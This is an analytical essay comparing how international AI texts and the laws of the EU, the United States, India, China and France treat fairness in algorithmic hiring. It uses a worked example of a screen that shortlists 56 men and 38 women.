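### The main international texts

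Four texts have some claim to set a common standard. The first was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. UNESCO's far wider membership adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights body separate from the European Union, opened its treaty on AI for signature. That month the United Nations General Assembly also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology.

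| | Who has accepted it | Legal force | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | 47 adherents | Not binding | Respect for values including "non-discrimination and equality", "fairness" and "social justice" |
| UNESCO recommendation | 193 member states in 2021 | Voluntary | "safeguard fairness and non-discrimination of any kind" |
| Council of Europe treaty | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding on those who ratify, once in force | "fair, just and equitable outcomes" |
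| Global Digital Compact | The General Assembly, without a vote | Not binding | An "equitable digital environment for all" |

The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. China, India and Russia do not adhere to the OECD principles, but as G20 members they welcomed a version of them in June 2019.

The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. On 23 October, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed no other ratification, so the treaty could not have taken effect by December. Only five signatories are outside Europe and its immediate neighbourhood: Canada,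 Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

None of the four texts defines fairness precisely enough to test whether a shortlist is fair. The OECD principles list equality, fairness and social justice separately, so the drafters presumably thought they differed, but they did not explain how. Ministers revised the principles in 2024 and left fairness undefined. UNESCO's members accepted that their principles could conflict and left each conflict to "a contextual assessment".

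Governments were more specific about procedure. Under the UNESCO recommendation, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a staff member who can correct the decision. That would give the applicant with the three-year gap the hearing she wants. Under the OECD principles, people should similarly get enough information to challenge a result that harms them.

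Article 10 is the part of the treaty closest to a theory of equality. Its first paragraph requires governments to make sure that AI respects equality and existing bans on discrimination. In the second, they undertake to overcome inequalities to achieve "fair, just and equitable outcomes". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) makes clear that governments must act against structural and historical inequalities, as well as stop employers from treating people worse without a good reason. This is much closer to substantive equality of opportunity than to formal equality of opportunity.

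But each country does this in line with its own obligations under domestic and international law. The drafters explained that they chose this wording because legal systems have different concepts and doctrines of equality, and that they deliberately kept the principles general. Sunstein found this sort of abstract agreement in constitutions.

The treaty's official English and French texts don't quite match either. The French text requires outcomes to be *impartiaux, justes et équitables*, using "impartial" where the English has "fair". A judge or a procedure can be impartial, but it is hard to see how a list of 56 men and 38 women could be.

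The treaty would also apply to private companies only indirectly. Governments must apply it to public authorities, but for private companies they may choose between applying its principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen to take other measures. The European Union will apply the principles through its own AI Act. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

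### Fair shares for countries

In the newest global texts, fairness mostly means fairness between countries. The Global Digital Compact refers to an equitable digital environment as part of a commitment to close digital divides within and between countries. It also calls for all countries, especially developing ones, to have an equal part in governing AI.

The declaration from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 has a similar emphasis. It opens with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all, and with the claim that AI will fulfil its promise only when its benefits are "shared by humanity". Its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed it, and according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*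 (2026), these included the United States, Russia and China.

Governments had promised a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the Compact, and the United Nations held the first one in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, then published their own summary of the discussion, which governments did not negotiate. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging convergence, one of which is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop AI and benefit from it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that human rights were also a recurring theme.

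At an event whose conclusions the Global Network Initiative published, people discussing the UN process complained that its scientific panel's report lacked language on bias and on harms specific to particular places. Several civil society groups said they had no chance to take part, and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

China's proposals cover fairness between people and between countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on developers to avoid discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. It also states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. In July 2025 the Chinese government released an action plan and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

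A government can support fair shares for countries without having a rule against biased hiring, much as Rawls's hierarchical society could claim equality with other peoples without granting it to its own members. The two are connected in practice, though, because software trained on very little data from a country will probably make more mistakes about its applicants. A better distribution of data and skills could therefore make shortlists fairer too.

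### A text from Riyadh

The Digital Cooperation Organization, based in Riyadh, has gone into more detail about fairness between people. Its members include Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Greece. Its *DCO Principles for Ethical AI* (2025) cover indirect as well as direct discrimination. Under these principles, companies should audit their systems regularly and change them if they find bias.

The principles come close to a measurable criterion, because they require outcomes to be "consistent across different demographic groups". Taken literally, that is demographic parity, and the company's shortlist fails it. But the same sentence calls for respect for regional differences and local values, and elsewhere the document states that people interpret principles differently according to their culture, religion and history. A branch could use those clauses to defend almost any gap between groups.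 The organisation's secretariat wrote the principles as guidance for member states, so they are better evidence of what officials will endorse than of what those countries' laws require.

### Do the texts show that cultures agree?

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of guidelines on AI ethics from governments, companies and other organisations. Justice or fairness appeared in 68 of them, second only to transparency, which appeared in 73. No principle appeared in all 84. In some guidelines, fairness meant preventing bias. In others it meant respect for diversity, a right to challenge decisions, or fair access to AI and its benefits. Most of the intergovernmental texts came later, so the count is now mainly of historical interest, but all four meanings appear in those later texts.

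In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion from Linking AI Principles, a database of more than 100 frameworks. He found that frameworks from Europe, China, Japan, Canada and several technology companies share themes including fairness. He suggests that people may arrive at fairness through rights in the West, social harmony in Confucian thought and divine justice in Islamic law, and that what matters is that they all recognise it as a question worth working on together.

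This would be a loose overlapping consensus, but the evidence for it is thin. Younas identified the themes from his own reading of the database's keywords and gives no counts. He also doesn't show that the people who wrote the Chinese frameworks reasoned from Confucian harmony, or that any others reasoned from Islamic law.

Younas notes that many frameworks cite or echo each other and sees this as a sign that cultures are creating an ethics together. It also means that the frameworks are not independent evidence of agreement. The G20 took its principles from the OECD, the Council of Europe used the OECD's definition of an AI system, and the Digital Cooperation Organization built on earlier international texts. A hundred documents could share the word "fairness" because a few dozen officials and academics read the same drafts. The shared vocabulary would still make it easier for a company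 to negotiate, but it would be weak evidence of what people in the countries involved think.

### The shortlist under European law

National law is a harder test, because a court has to reach a verdict. Suppose group A in the hiring example is men and group B is women, so the screen shortlists 56 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The software takes no account of sex, and nobody meant to keep women out.

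European Union law allows a woman rejected for a job to complain of indirect discrimination. Giannopoulos and colleagues explain that a neutral practice is unlawful if it puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and pursues it by necessary and proportionate means. A court would therefore ask first whether the gap between men and women is large enough to need explaining, and then whether the employer can justify the practice.

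The first step has no fixed threshold. In a British case in 1999, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had the two years' service that employees needed to claim unfair dismissal. The EU's Court of Justice thought this difference was, on its face, too small to meet the first step. The women's rate in that case was 89% of the men's. In the hiring example it is 68%, so the company would probably have to justify its screen.

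The company would offer equalised odds as its defence, answering that the screen finds 80% of the qualified applicants of each sex, and that fewer women reach the list because fewer of those who applied were qualified. The woman could reply that "qualified" only means that head office would have rated her highly, or that the screen would work as well if it ignored career gaps. A court that accepted either argument could find the screen's aim badly defined or the screen unnecessary. European law sets the order in which the parties argue, but it doesn't specify which mathematical measure the judge should use.

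The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the people who build and use such software. It classes systems that filter or rank job applicants as high-risk, so developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The rules on indirect discrimination apply whether or not the duties are postponed.

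### The four-fifths guideline in the United States

American law calls the same idea disparate impact. Under 1978 federal guidelines, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of it. The company's screen falls below that threshold, with a ratio of 0.68. The gap is also about two and a half standard errors, which is more than American courts usually attribute to chance.

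Other versions of the screen would fail as well:

| Screen | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's screen | 56 | 38 | 0.68 |
| The same, but finding every qualified woman | 56 | 44 | 0.79 |
| The version with predictive parity | 56 | 28 | 0.50 |
| A perfect screen | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |

A perfect screen does worse under the guideline than the company's flawed one, because the guideline is a relaxed form of demographic parity. An employer whose screen fails the guideline can still win the case by showing that the screen is related to the job and necessary for the business, unless the applicant can point to an equally good method that excludes fewer women. A perfect screen would be easy to defend this way, as long as the court trusted the definition of "qualified".

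The company could not lower the cut-off for women until it reached 45 names. In 1991 Congress banned employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. So American law treats unequal results as possible evidence of discrimination but forbids the most direct way of equalising them. The company would have to change what the screen measures instead.

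In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules as far as the law allowed. According to the order, these rules pressure employers to consider race and sex to avoid being sued, which conflicts with treating people as individuals. Supporters answer that the rules catch barriers that nobody can prove are deliberate, a serious concern with software because it has no intentions. The order's title refers to restoring "equality of opportunity", which its opponents would also say they are defending.

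The federal agency that handles employment discrimination complaints then closed the ones that rested on disparate impact alone. Applicants can still sue employers themselves, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and a president cannot repeal a statute. In May 2025 a judge in California let older applicants pursue a collective disparate impact claim against Workday, whose software many employers use for hiring. Some states and cities also have their own rules. New York City requires employers who use such software to publish an independent audit with ratios like the 0.68 above, although it does not set a minimum ratio. A woman rejected in 2026 therefore has much the same legal rights as one rejected in 2024, but the federal government is less likely to help her use them.

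### India: quotas in public jobs, few rules in private ones

India's constitution guarantees equal opportunity in public employment and, in the same article, lets the state reserve posts for disadvantaged classes that lack adequate representation. In 1976 several Supreme Court judges described reservations as part of equality of opportunity, not an exception to it. The central government reserves 15% of posts for the Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for the Scheduled Tribes, 27% for other disadvantaged classes and 10% for poorer people outside those groups.

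Public employers in India often set lower qualifying marks for reserved posts. After a court ruled against doing this for promotions, parliament amended the constitution in 2000 to allow it. India's constitution therefore protects a method that the US Congress banned in 1991. European Union law falls between the two. The Court of Justice has let employers prefer a woman who is as well qualified as the man, but in 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule under which a less qualified woman could get a university post.

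None of this requires a private company to reserve posts. A law in force since November 2025 forbids private employers from discriminating by sex when they recruit, but it is unsettled whether a neutral screen with a gap of 56 to 38 would break it. The Supreme Court accepted the idea of indirect discrimination in 2021, but in a case that women army officers brought against the state under the constitution.

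A Dalit applicant to the company would be in an even weaker position. India punishes people who enforce untouchability, including in employment, but has no general statute that would let her challenge a private employer's shortlisting figures. India therefore has the strongest correction for caste in government jobs but offers little protection against a private company's software. A company that inferred "the Indian view of fairness" from the constitution would misjudge its own legal position.

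### China: a right to an explanation

Chinese law bans hiring discrimination based on ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief, among other grounds. It has no threshold like the four-fifths rule and no settled definition of indirect discrimination, so a woman whose only evidence was the figures of 56 and 38 would probably find it hard to win.

Chinese courts do act against open discrimination, and they have extended the ban beyond the grounds listed in the law. In 2019 a hotel resort in Zhejiang province rejected a job applicant, stating that it did so because she came from Henan, a province whose people face widespread prejudice. A court in Hangzhou ruled that this was unlawful and awarded her 10,000 yuan. China's Supreme People's Court later made the case a model for other judges. The EU's equality directives do not cover discrimination based on a person's home region within a country,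 so Chinese law protects applicants better on this point.

China's rules on algorithms came largely from anger at companies that charged loyal customers more than new ones. The data protection law of 2021 requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be *gongping* and *gongzheng*, the same words used in China's 2019 AI principles. It specifically forbids unreasonable differences in prices and other terms of trade. Separate rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. These rules cover services offered to the public, but not a company's internal screening.

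The data protection law may help the applicant who has the gap more than it helps the union representative. If software alone makes a decision that greatly affects someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse the decision. This gives the applicant a way to object to her score, but it doesn't set a standard for how many women should be on the list.

### France: a rule without the figures

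France applies the same European rules as its neighbours, so a gap between men and women would lead to the same argument there. The argument would differ if groups A and B were applicants of French and North African descent. The French constitution promises equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not be based on people's ethnic origin or race, but could use objective facts such as name, nationality or place of birth.

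The company's French branch may therefore be unable to produce the figures that would reveal indirect discrimination. It could still test for discrimination by sending matching applications under different names, and French courts accept the results as evidence. France also bans discrimination by place of residence, which gives some protection to people from poor suburbs where many families are of immigrant origin. Defenders of the French approach fear that official categories would deepen the divisions they measure, and point out that the wartime Vichy regime used lists of Jews to carry out persecution. Critics answer that the state cannot correct inequalities if it refuses to collect data on them.

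The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. It is unclear how far this permission extends in France, given the 2007 ruling.

### Why the verdicts differ

The result also depends on who is in the two groups.

| | Men and women | Ethnic groups or castes | Two regions of one country |
|---|---|---|---|
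| EU outside France | Company must justify the gap | Company must justify the gap | Not covered by EU directives |
| France | Company must justify the gap | Same rule, but figures are hard to collect | Partly covered through place of residence |
| United States | Fails the guideline, company must justify it if sued | Same | Not covered by federal law |
| India (private company) | Unsettled | No clear rule on figures | No clear rule on figures |
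| China | Hard to challenge on figures alone | Hard to challenge on figures alone | Open refusal is unlawful, figures alone are weak |

Lawyers have carried the rule against indirect discrimination between countries with very different moral traditions, which suggests that national laws don't simply express each culture's conception of fairness. The US Supreme Court set out the idea in 1971, when it ruled against a power company whose diploma and test requirements kept black workers out of better jobs. Britain copied it into its sex discrimination law in 1975, the European Community adopted it, and the Indian Supreme Court drew on foreign cases, including the American one, in 2021. The US government has since turned against the rule.

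Politics best explains the American retreat, because the country changed presidents between 2024 and 2025 while its culture changed little. This explanation also fits the split between the parties that Mourali and colleagues found.

Legal history probably explains more of the lasting differences. American law uses racial counts because civil rights lawyers needed evidence against segregation. India's reservations grew out of colonial policy and a 1932 pact between Ambedkar and Gandhi. China regulated prices before it regulated hiring because shoppers complained. Each solution then shaped what the next generation of lawyers and voters considered normal.

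Culture may still affect which borrowed rules survive. French universalism is arguably a cultural value as well as a legal doctrine, and Indian law addresses caste because caste matters in Indian life. But a law can also shape the values that people later use to justify it, and a comparison of five legal systems cannot separate the two effects. The comparison does show that a company should not treat a difference between two countries' laws as proof that their people disagree about fairness.

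### What the common texts exclude and leave open

The international texts rule some things out. A branch that refused to shortlist women would conflict with all the main texts that address discrimination, and with China's initiative and the principles from Riyadh. A system that gave people no reasons and no way to complain would conflict with the OECD and UNESCO recommendations and, where it affected human rights, with the treaty. UNESCO's members, including China, also agreed that nobody should use AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance", which is more specific than anything they wrote about fairness. UNESCO's recommendation is voluntary, so a government that breaks this commitment is more likely to be embarrassed than punished.

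The texts do not settle which groups are protected. UNESCO's list of characteristics that should not affect access to AI includes descent, which United Nations human rights bodies interpret as covering caste, but does not name sexual orientation. The principles from Riyadh give nationality and cultural background as examples, but not religion or political opinion. Most of these lists end with a general phrase or begin with "such as", so governments that disagree about whether to protect gay applicants or religious minorities could all endorse them.

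The texts also leave open how large a gap is acceptable, what makes an applicant qualified, and whether an employer may prefer members of a group that has suffered discrimination, so the company could not use them to decide whether to shortlist 38 women or 45. Article 10 of the treaty commits governments to overcoming inequality, but an Indian quota and an American ban on separate cut-offs could both count as ways of doing so.
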